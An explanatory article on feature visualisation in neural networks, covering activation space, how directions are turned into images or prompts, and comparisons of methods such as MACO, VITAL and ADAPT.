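# Combinations of neurons as vectors in activation space: how they are visualised and what the basis-vector view assumes

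## Neurons, activation space and what the vector view takes for granted

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", through a long series of simple calculations done by units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons at the same stage form a layer. The first layer takes in the pixels, the second takes in the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. Nobody specifies what each neuron in between should do. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are correct, and what any given neuron's activation represents is still an open question afterwards.

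Interpretability is the field that tries to answer that question. One of its older methods, feature visualisation, uses a computer search to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, so that a person can guess what the neuron detects. The method also works on mixtures of neurons. Researchers usually treat a layer as a space, each neuron as an axis, and any mixture of neurons as a vector in that space. This description is convenient, and much later interpretability work relies on it, but it also makes assumptions that are easy to miss because most of them look like definitions.

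### A layer with two neurons

In a layer with two neurons, an input might give the first neuron an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 4. The pair (3, 4) is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It can be drawn on graph paper as a point 3 across and 4 up, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Activation space is the whole plane, with one axis for each neuron and one point for each input. Another input might give the point (1, 0). Real layers have hundreds of axes, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

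The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basis vectors, each with one neuron at 1 and the other at 0. Every point on the plane is a linear combination of them, which means a sum of their multiples, such as (3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). A direction is a vector without regard to its length, so (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) share one direction because each combines the first and second neurons in the ratio 3 to 4. Directions are usually written at length 1. By Pythagoras, the length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

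The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the activations (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. When the direction has length 1, as it does here, the dot product is the projection, which is how far the point lies along that direction. In this example the projection equals the full length of the activation vector because the vector points in exactly that direction. The dot product with the basis vector (1, 0) is 3, the first neuron's activation, so reading a single neuron is a special case of reading a direction. The dot product with (0.8, −0.6) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because that direction is at a right angle to the activation vector.

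Neurons themselves compute dot products. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In the networks discussed here, a function called ReLU ("rectified linear unit") then replaces any negative total with 0. A neuron in the next layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no constant would output 5 for the example input. With weights (−0.6, −0.8), its total would be −5 and its output 0. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on tracing such connections by hand, describes every neuron in its network this way, as a linear combination of the previous layer's neurons followed by ReLU. Each layer therefore responds to directions in the layer below it, which is probably the best reason to take directions seriously.

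### From two neurons to a cube

Most of the early work used GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it runs the same detectors at every position in the image. *Layers of a CNN* describes how a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides along the image and takes the dot product with each small part of it, after which ReLU gives the activations. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each position, and a layer has many filters.

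Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the result as a cube. Two of its dimensions are the height and width of the image, and the third is the channels. Each channel is one detector applied at every position, and each cell holds one activation.

The word "neuron" now has two meanings. Strictly, it means one cell, a single detector at a single position, but it is also used loosely for the whole channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* distinguishes them, counting hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a blog summary of later work on the same network, refers to "hundreds of neurons" in each layer, which only makes sense if it means channels. When researchers publish an image "of a neuron", they have nearly always visualised a channel.

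"The space" has the same double meaning. Suppose a layer has 10 × 10 positions and 500 channels, so 50,000 cells. The values at one position form a vector of 500 numbers, so one photograph gives a hundred points in a space of 500 dimensions. If the entire cube is treated as one vector, the photograph gives a single point in a space of 50,000 dimensions. A direction in the smaller space can only represent a mix of detectors, such as fur together with round edges, wherever they appear. In the larger space, a direction can also represent where they appear, such as fur on the left and round edges in the middle.

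The smaller space is the usual choice for mixtures of channels. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) took a million ImageNet photographs and collected the activation vector, with perhaps 512 entries, at one random position in each. They used these vectors to map what the layer represents.

Much of either space stays empty, for two reasons. ReLU never lets an activation fall below zero, so in the two-neuron example every point lies in the upper right quarter of the sheet. Each further neuron halves the share again, and with 500 channels the activations occupy one corner out of 2⁵⁰⁰. (A direction may still have negative entries. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is a perfectly good one, and amounts to "the first neuron without the second", even though no input's activations can lie along it.)

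The other reason is that photographs are not arbitrary. Carter and colleagues observe that mixing a couple of hundred basis neurons can produce any activation vector, so the space is exponentially large and its interesting points are hard to find. Even if 500 channels could only be on or off, they would allow about 10¹⁵⁰ patterns, and a million photographs would produce at most a million of them. The map in their article shows only the part of the space that the sampled images reach, which they describe as a manifold, roughly a curved sheet inside the larger space. It can be easy to write down a vector and make an image for it even if no photograph produces an activation vector close to it.

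### How the 2017 article arrives at vectors

The vector view entered feature visualisation somewhat indirectly. In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly discuss how to get good images of single channels. One of their worries is that searching for such an image tends to produce one extreme example and hide the variety in what a neuron responds to. They therefore make several images at once and reward differences between them.

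Often the varied images still fit one category. For example, one channel in a late layer responds to balls, and its images show several kinds of ball that look unlike each other. But the images for unit 55 of the layer mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars, which share no everyday category. The article takes such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units of meaning for a neural network.

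Three years later, Olah and colleagues returned to the same unit in *Zoom In* and gave a slightly different list of what it responds to: cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They considered whether the unit detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, but rejected this because the images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This is a judgement by people looking at pictures, and the change in the list suggests that such judgements can vary somewhat. Still, there seems to be no doubt that the unit responds to both cats and cars.

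Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), applies the term only if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations alters the network's behaviour on both. The 2017 images address only the first condition.

Why should mixed neurons matter so much? *Zoom In* answers with a small calculation. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time. Tracing how a network gets from pixels to a label by reading its weights becomes very hard if many neurons are like this. (The essay's own explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer spreads features over shared neurons to fit more of them in.)

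In 2017, the next question was what the right units are, if not neurons. *Feature Visualization* observes that combinations of neurons work together to represent an image, and describes these combinations geometrically. It defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations and treats individual neurons as the basis vectors of that space, so that a combination of neurons is a vector in it.

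The article confuses activations with basis vectors by calling the activations themselves basis vectors. An activation is a number, such as the 3 or the 4 in the example, so it is a coordinate. The basis vector is the axis along which that coordinate is measured. The definition also does not specify a layer, or whether the space belongs to one position or to the whole cube. *Zoom In* later specifies the layer part, defining a direction as a linear combination of neurons in one layer.

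Treating neurons as basis vectors of activation space makes neurons and combinations of neurons the same kind of object, so any method that works on one works on the other. It also makes it easier to ask whether basis directions are easier to interpret than other directions. The article's provisional answer, based on the authors' experience and two earlier studies, is that random directions are often interpretable too, though less often than neurons.

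The authors say they have "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions" and that particularly meaningful directions may not exist. Their argument starts from a doubt about neurons, but it leaves many more candidates to examine, because even two neurons have infinitely many directions between their axes. It offers no rule for choosing among them.

### Five premises

Up to a point the vector view cannot be wrong. Any list of numbers is a vector, and calling a layer's activations a point in space commits nobody to anything. The commitments come in when someone picks a direction, makes an image for it and says that the image shows a feature, that is, a property of the input that the network represents. The 2017 article does not set these commitments out as a list, and its authors openly doubt some of them. Taken apart, the step from vector to feature rests on five premises:

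1. Neurons are the natural axes of the space.
2. The dot product with a direction measures how much of a feature is present.
3. An image that maximises the dot product shows what the feature is.
4. A feature is one direction.
5. The activations of one layer are the place to look.

The premise about axes is the easiest to overlook, because a graph is usually drawn with its axes already in place. If we rotate the axes to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the point (3, 4) has the coordinates (5, 0). The rotation loses no information, but what looked like a mixture of two neurons now looks like a single unit at 5 and another at 0. Geometry alone does not favour either description. Any reason to use neurons as the axes has to come from what the network does with them, such as applying ReLU to each one separately.

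The dot product can be higher for an input that matches the direction less closely. The example input lies exactly along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has a dot product of 5. An input with activations (10, 0) has a dot product of 6 because its activation vector is longer, even though the second neuron, which makes up the larger part of the direction, is inactive. This second input may well contain more of the feature, since a neuron in the next layer with those weights would respond more to it. But Carter and colleagues, who call the dot product the normal choice for visualising a direction, found it helpful to multiply it by the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and the direction. That leaves the first input at 5 and reduces the second to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, which reverses their order. Barez and colleagues claim only that the projection measures a feature's strength approximately.

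The premise about images also involves a human observer. The search for an image starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the dot product, with extra constraints to keep the result legible. The search isn't limited to values that photographs produce. It may end at (30, 40) when no photograph gets past (6, 8), in which case the image shows a person how the network responds to an input it would never receive. Even a faithful image of the extreme doesn't explain the ordinary range, and unit 55 shows how much a single picture could leave out.

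The claim that networks represent each feature as one direction could be false. It is the first of three claims that Olah and colleagues label speculative in *Zoom In*. The direction need not align with a single neuron, and the essay allows for directions that combine several. Barez and colleagues discuss the claim under its current name, the linear representation hypothesis. They distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which this is true of only some concepts. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings and cite several counterexamples.

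The straight-line assumption can fail when a graded property of the input, such as the tilt of a line, moves the activations along a curve. Suppose that as the tilt increases, the activations follow an arc from (5, 0) through (3, 4) to (0, 5). Their projection on (0.6, 0.8) rises from 3 to 5 and then falls to 4, even though the tilt increases throughout. No single straight direction captures the arc. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues on its site that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes like this, and calls the straight-line assumption fundamentally limiting. Goodfire is not a neutral source, since it is promoting its own method there, but it grants that existing tools have achieved quite a lot with straight lines.

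The last premise concerns where to look for features. A layer's activations record what has reached that layer, but not what the rest of the network will do with it. At (3, 4), the second neuron is more active than the first, but if every later weight on it is zero, it has no effect on the rest of the network. A comment under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with gradients, which measure how much a later quantity would change if each activation changed slightly. In the small example discussed there, the gradients reveal a direction that the activations alone do not. A feature may also be spread over more than one layer. Researchers found a direction at one place in a language model that steers it towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not rule out other representations of refusal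 elsewhere in the model.

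## How a direction is turned into an image

The idea of searching for an image that activates a chosen neuron dates from 2009, and *Feature Visualization* credits it to Erhan and colleagues. Extending it from neurons to directions requires almost no extra mathematics. Making the image readable to a person is much more work, and the methods used affect what the image shows.

### The objective and its gradient

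Let x be the image, φ(x) the layer's activation vector for that image, and v the direction. The search looks for the x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

⟨φ(x), v⟩ − λR(x)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In a convolutional network, φ(x) can be the activation vector at one position or the sum of the vectors at all positions. (The usual images of whole channels correspond to the second option.)

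To know which way to change each pixel, the computer needs the gradient, here the rate at which the dot product changes as each pixel changes. The dot product is v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …, and the entries of v stay fixed, so its gradient is

v₁∇φ₁(x) + v₂∇φ₂(x) + …

The gradient of the projection is the sum of the neurons' gradients, each weighted by its entry in v. For example, brightening a certain pixel might raise the first neuron's activation at a rate of 2 and lower the second's at a rate of 1. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the projection rises at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so the search brightens the pixel. If v is (0, 1), which represents the second neuron alone, the rate is −1, so the search darkens the pixel. In general, a single neuron i corresponds to v = eᵢ, the basis vector with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, so only that neuron's gradient remains in the sum.

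One backward pass through the network gives these rates for all pixels. The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, recalculates, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this update for a single unit and warns that it finds only a local maximum, so another starting image may lead to a different one. Each step for a direction uses a weighted sum of its neurons' gradients, but those gradients change as the image changes, so the finished image is not a blend of the finished images for the neurons.

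An image can be made for any choice of weights on the neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) makes one image for all the neurons that contribute to a prediction by maximising the sum of their activations. This is equivalent to using a direction with equal entries for those neurons and zeros elsewhere. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a network's activations to predict the response of a region of human visual cortex, and searches for images that maximise that prediction. The resulting images reliably produced responses in the targeted regions when people viewed them in a brain scanner.

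A classifier's class scores usually correspond to directions too. In most image classifiers, the score for "tabby cat" is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant, so maximising it is the same as maximising the dot product of those activations with the class's weights. Researchers mostly test their methods on class scores, where they know what the image should show. They have no such reference for a direction in the middle of a network.

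### Searching a dataset instead

A simpler way to study a direction is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones whose activations have the largest projections onto it. These images are real, and the collection also includes photographs with weaker projections, so it can show more than the extremes.

Optimised images and photographs that activate a unit can be used to check each other. In *Feature Visualization*, the first optimised image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. In a more varied set of optimised images, some have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur texture is a better guess. The photographs broadly confirm this. One shows a spoon with a texture and colour close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

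It is hard to tell from photographs what causes a high projection and what merely accompanies the cause. If most of the animals in a collection stand on grass, most of the top photographs for an ear detector will show grass too. An optimised image should contain grass only if grass itself raises the projection.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sampling problem that arises when researchers keep every image whose activation passes some threshold. If a feature rarely responds strongly, most of the selected images will have only just passed, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. Taking only the top few images avoids choosing a threshold, but may show a handful of extreme cases from one particular collection.

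### Why the plain search ends in noise

Without any penalty, the search finds images that activate the target strongly but look like static. Their patterns are high-frequency, so brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs with small, often invisible changes that cause a network to make large errors.

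They do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but they name one likely cause. Many convolutional layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two placements of the filter and pixel 4 under only one, so the gradient tends to be stronger at every other pixel. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations by summarising small blocks of it, have a similar effect. The search adds this checkerboard pattern to the image at each step.

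A more general reason is that photographs are a tiny share of all possible pixel grids. Training shaped the network's responses only to photographs, but the dot product has no term that favours them.

### Penalties, transformations and learned priors

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies. Total variation, a common choice for R(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises static much more than a smooth gradient. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. But both methods also suppress edges, which are high-frequency too, and the network may well be responding to them.

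Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly and at random before each step. A pattern that only works when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect when it moves by a few pixels, while an eye is still an eye. Even small transformations help a lot, and researchers often add them to a penalty. For example, *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and a sequence of random transformations together, with directions from a sparse autoencoder as its targets. (A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of directions from activations.)

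The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a separate model of what real images look like. This limits the search to images that an image generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

Weaker penalties create the same ambiguity to a lesser degree. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising an activation minus λR(x) is mathematically the same as assuming that natural images occur with probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)) and then picking the most probable image given the activation. With total variation as the penalty, this means assuming that smoother images are more common, so the smoothness of the resulting picture may come entirely from the penalty.

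### The 2017 recipe

The method behind most of the images in *Feature Visualization* stores the image as a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine, and adjusts those waves instead of pixels. Any image can be stored this way, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones, so the method scales each wave to roughly its typical strength in a photograph. An equal step then changes the broad waves more than the fine ones, so broad shapes form quickly and fine noise slowly.

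Colours need the same treatment because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. These correlations were measured in the training images and used to switch to colour coordinates that vary independently.

Each image took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimisation method that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the computer:

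1. padded the image by 16 pixels;
2. shifted it by up to 16 pixels;
3. scaled it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
4. rotated it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
5. shifted it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. cropped the padding.

Storing an image as waves adds no penalty and doesn't change which image is best. But it does change the route the search takes, and when there are many local maxima, the route determines where the search ends up. It is hard to tell whether this parameterisation only speeds the search up or also steers it towards smoother results. The images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it only adds speed. But it still seemed to reduce the noise when every other remedy was switched off, which suggests that it also affects where the search ends up.

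### When the dot product favours the wrong neurons

The dot product can still be higher for an image that matches the direction less closely, and the problem gets worse with more neurons. Take a layer with three neurons and the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the first two. One image gives the activations (10, 0, 10) and another gives (4, 4, 0). The second image matches the direction perfectly. The first activates only one of the two neurons in the mix, and it activates the neuron outside the mix just as strongly. But the dot products are 10/√2 ≈ 7.07 for the first image and 8/√2 ≈ 5.66 for the second, so the search ranks the first higher.

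Since one neuron in the mix can make up for the other, the search can increase only the one that is easier to activate. The third neuron also has no effect on the dot product. The activations (10, 0, 100) would still have a dot product of 7.07, although an image that produced them would mostly show whatever the third neuron detects.

The cosine correction in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* has a general form that allows any power of the cosine, with h for the activation vector:

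(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The double bars stand for length. With n = 0 this is the plain dot product, and higher values of n give more weight to the angle. In the example, (10, 0, 10) has length 14.14, so its cosine is 7.07/14.14 = 0.5. The cosine for (4, 4, 0) is 1. With n = 1 the scores become 3.54 and 5.66, and the order reverses. The activations (10, 0, 100) fall to 0.50. (Taken literally, n = 1 also squares the sign away, so a program has to rule out images that point in the opposite direction.)

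Using the cosine alone would not favour images that activate the direction strongly, because (0.04, 0.04, 0) would score as well as (4, 4, 0). *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses this objective for directions that stand for named concepts, such as "boat" or "horse". On its own, the objective often produced high-frequency artefacts, so the paper added the random transformations from 2017. The images then looked consistent with the photographs closest to each concept.

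The correction also changes the meaning of an image for a single neuron. With v = eᵢ, maximising the plain dot product produces an image that activates the neuron. Maximising the cosine-weighted version favours an image that activates the neuron while keeping the layer's other activations as small as possible, which few photographs may do. It also treats all neurons as comparable, so a neuron with typically large activations dominates the length of h. Carter and colleagues found that rescaling the space to even out such differences can improve the images, though they did not yet fully understand why.

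### Fixing the frequencies in advance

The 2017 recipe worked on the networks of the time, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on modern ones, however many transformations they add. They tested it on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured the average strength of each frequency. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do.

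Their method, MACO, has no λ to tune. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the search can still vary the image's content widely. It takes 256 steps and needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

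The evaluation used 500 images per method, each for one ImageNet class, on three networks. One measure was the distance inside the network between each image and real photographs of its class. On the vision transformer, it was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the 2017 method, where lower is better. Six other classifiers also labelled the images. For images made with FlexiViT, another transformer, they chose the intended class 64 to 96 percent of the time with MACO and 25 to 61 percent with the 2017 method.

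In a separate experiment, 174 people judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate an output unit more. Those who had first seen MACO's images for the unit did significantly better than those who had seen the 2017 kind. The 2017 images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

Making the images more natural lowered their class scores. On FlexiViT, MACO's images had an average class score of 5.12. Removing the crops, the noise and the mask that fades out unimportant areas raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less like real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image need not be a good explanation, and that some of a network's unusual behaviour may only appear in images with an unnatural mix of frequencies. They also applied MACO to directions made of several neurons, but they give only example images for these, without scores.

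### Matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of it. For a neuron in the middle of the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

For each channel, the computer sorts the activations at all positions from smallest to largest, does the same for the references, and changes the pixels to reduce the differences between the two sorted lists. Suppose a layer has four positions and a channel that detects balls. A typical photograph with one ball might give the sorted list (0, 0, 1, 9). Maximising the channel would fill the image with balls and give (9, 9, 9, 9), which matches the photograph's list poorly. Sorting discards the positions, so the ball can appear anywhere.

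For neurons in the middle of the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target. To visualise a direction, the method finds the position in each reference image where the activation vector has the highest cosine similarity with the direction. It places the direction's entries there as the starting relevances and traces them back through the network. The direction therefore determines which parts of the reference images the method copies.

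The methods were compared on five networks by giving the class images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table shows the percentage of images for which CLIP's first choice was the intended class.

| Network | Real photographs | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.11 | 6.73 | 12.87 | 66.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.66 | 2.77 | 7.20 | 63.53 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.64 | 4.87 | 9.33 | 58.70 |
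| ViT-L-16 | 64.78 | 1.67 | 3.93 | 68.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.83 | 10.30 | 17.53 | 55.97 |

These are large gaps, but VITAL had photographs of the right class to copy from and the other two methods did not. Mixing 20 photographs from outside the class into the references for ResNet50 lowered VITAL's score from 66.62 to 47.30. Reference photographs also bring back the problem of accompanying objects, although the relevance weights should reduce it.

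A more informative result about the dot product is that ResNet50 gave the intended label to only 29 percent of the MACO images made with ResNet50 itself. A high score for one class does not stop the scores of other classes from rising even higher, just as the third neuron could rise unnoticed in the example above. One image for "Maltese dog" got "silky terrier" as its top label and "coral reef" as its second. The 29 percent is hard to reconcile with the 82 to 97 percent that Fel and colleagues report when other classifiers labelled MACO's images for a related network, ResNetV2. The networks, image sizes and software all differed, and these differences apparently affect the results a great deal.

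Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most activate each of 90 neurons in the middle of ResNet50. They scored each method by how often its image activated the neuron more than a photograph did, so 0.5 would mean that the two are on a par. VITAL scored 0.56, MACO 0.26 and the 2017 method 0.31. The images that MACO and the 2017 method produced by maximising a neuron therefore usually activated it less than the best photographs did. In a test on nine such neurons, modelled on the covered-photograph task, 42 participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the 2017 method. For directions, the only evidence is again a set of example pictures, such as separate images for a rabbit's face, ears and fur.

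### Sampling typical images

Even with a perfect model of natural images, picking the single best image could mislead. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues apply this argument to optimised images and propose sampling typical ones instead. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is its activation, they sample images with probability proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)). At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows, strongly activating images become more common. They draw the samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and push each step towards higher activation.

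Their test used 100 random features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had learned from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people who did not know which method had produced the images then rated how clearly each set of four shared a concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. This is the most direct comparison here for directions that are not neurons or classes, though it used only four raters and left out VITAL. The diffusion model is also a learned prior, which introduces ambiguity. The authors acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

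### Text in place of images

A language model's input is text, split into units called tokens (words or pieces of words). A token can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can, so the computer can't adjust a prompt along a gradient. It has to replace whole tokens and check the effect.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) searches for prompts that activate directions from a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The search starts with single tokens and repeatedly adds likely next tokens or inserts tokens in the middle, keeping the prompts with the highest activations. It then swaps individual tokens, choosing candidates from the model's predictions or from a gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would raise the activation. Several groups of prompts develop separately so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others.

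The gradient was a poor guide to which replacements would improve a prompt. GCG is an earlier method that uses the gradient to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. In a test of GCG, replacements with good gradient estimates improved the prompt hardly more often than those with worse estimates, though their improvements tended to be larger. This is probably to be expected, since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a word is a larger change.

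For 70.4 percent of 486 directions from six layers, ADAPT found a more strongly activating prompt than GCG did. It also beat BEAST on 84.0 percent of the directions and EPO on 78.6 percent. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 directions by how clearly they showed the pattern in the best examples from a dataset. They rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's.

Penalising unnatural text helped much less than penalising unnatural images. With stronger penalties, GCG found weaker activations, and a moderate penalty did not significantly improve the human ratings, even though GCG's prompts are usually gibberish. Perhaps the vocabulary already limits how unnatural a prompt can be, because every prompt consists of real tokens, while an image can consist of patterns that occur in no photograph.

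Cardoso and colleagues also looked for prompts that activate two directions at once. Maximising the sum of the two activations has the same problem as the dot product, because (10, 0) scores higher than (4, 4). To favour balanced activations, they instead raised each activation to the power 0.1, added the results, and raised the total to the power 10. This scores (10, 0) at 10 and (4, 4) at 4,096. The method worked for pairs in which one direction responds to a few specific words, such as "bit" and "little", and the other to a broad context, such as text about Marvel films. It failed for other pairs, because the two directions required different words in the same place.

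## Images of added, blended and averaged neuron activations

*Feature Visualization* combined neurons in images before ADAPT produced prompts for two directions at once. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, and the image for the sum is a black-and-white mosaic. They compare this to arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" − "man" + "woman" gives a vector near "queen". However, the search makes a new image for whatever vector it receives, while a program working with word vectors looks up the existing word closest to the result.

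Lucid, the code library published with the article, visualises a pair of neurons by adding the activations of the two channels and searching for an image that maximises the sum. The default pair in its notebook consists of channels labelled "large fluffy" and "art", which belong to different layers. The search still works across layers, but such a pair is not a direction in either layer's activation space.

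The notebook's saved output also includes scores, apparently the value of the total after 512 steps. The fluffy channel alone reached 791 and the art channel alone 1,147. The image for both reached 1,273, far below the separate scores' sum of 1,938 and only 11 percent above the art channel alone. The total doesn't show whether both channels are moderately active in that image or the art channel accounts for nearly everything.

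### When the image for a sum is a mixture

Suppose the search could choose between only three images. Image A gives two neurons the activations (10, 0), image B gives (0, 10) and image C gives (6, 6). A is the best image for the first neuron, B is the best for the second, and C is the best for their sum, because it scores 12 while A and B score 10 each. C need not look like a blend of the other two. If A were a patch of fur and B a wheel, C might be a tennis ball, which averaging the pixels of A and B would not produce.

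If C gives only (4, 4), its total is 8, and the image with the highest sum is A or B. The picture meant to represent both neurons then activates only one of them. An image that activates both has the highest sum in this example only if its two activations add up to more than 10. Whether such an image exists depends on the network and can't be determined by adding the vectors.

Images of whole channels allow a further possibility, since they add up activations over all positions. An image with A's pattern on the left half and B's on the right would give about (5, 5), which ties with A and B. Two patterns side by side are therefore weak evidence that the neurons interact. The black-and-white mosaic is better evidence, because the tiles and the missing colour occupy the same places. (It is probably also an easy case, since removing the colour from a mosaic leaves its tiles intact.)

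An image for u + v shows, at minimum, that the two activations have a high total in response to it. If each activation is also high when read separately, one image can activate both neurons. It doesn't follow that photographs contain this combination, or that any later neuron responds to the sum as a unit.

### Interpolating between two neurons

Interpolation shifts the weight from one neuron to the other in steps and makes an image at each step. One sequence in the announcement of *Feature Visualization* runs from a neuron for artistic patterns to a neuron for lizard eyes in six images. If φ₁(x) and φ₂(x) are the activations of the two channels, each frame maximises

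(1 − t)φ₁(x) + tφ₂(x)

with t rising from 0 to 1. The middle frame, at t = 0.5, has the same best image as the plain sum, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged.

A tutorial in Lucid uses five frames with the weights below. The table applies them to the example images, with both versions of C.

| Weights on the two neurons | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (6, 6) | Weaker C (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
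| 1 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With the stronger C, the best images in order are A, A, C, B, B. The sequence jumps twice and shows the mixture only in the middle. The weaker C doesn't appear at any weighting, because A or B always scores at least 5. This method can therefore miss an image that activates both neurons moderately. A gradual sequence requires many images between the extremes, which some pairs seem to have. In the tutorial's second frame, at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, ovals begin to appear in the art pattern.

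Frames made separately are hard to compare. The search starts from random noise, so the same objective produces a different layout each time. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that eyes and other landmarks appear in different places from frame to frame, which obscures the smaller differences caused by the change in weights. Two techniques reduce the problem.

The first is to build each frame partly from numbers that all the frames share:

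Pᵢ = σ(Pᵢ,unique + P_shared)

Here Pᵢ is frame i, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it mostly determines where large shapes go, while the unique part supplies each frame's detail. Lucid's tutorial first shares everything, which makes all the frames identical. It then gives each frame its own full-resolution part and adds six coarser grids, the smallest 8 × 8, which are shared by the frames or change gradually along the sequence. In the resulting frames, a yellow swirl in the top left corner turns into an eye in the same place.

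Any frame could still become any image. As with storing an image as waves, sharing only changes which of several good solutions the search is likely to reach. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, each adjusted to minimise (z² − 1)², which has its minimum at both 1 and −1. Suppose x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1. Optimised separately, x goes to 1 and y to −1. If both contain a shared number, the pull on x is stronger (1.5 against about 0.4), so the shared number rises, carries y past zero, and both end at 1. In the same way, an eye that could have formed in either corner forms in the same corner in both frames.

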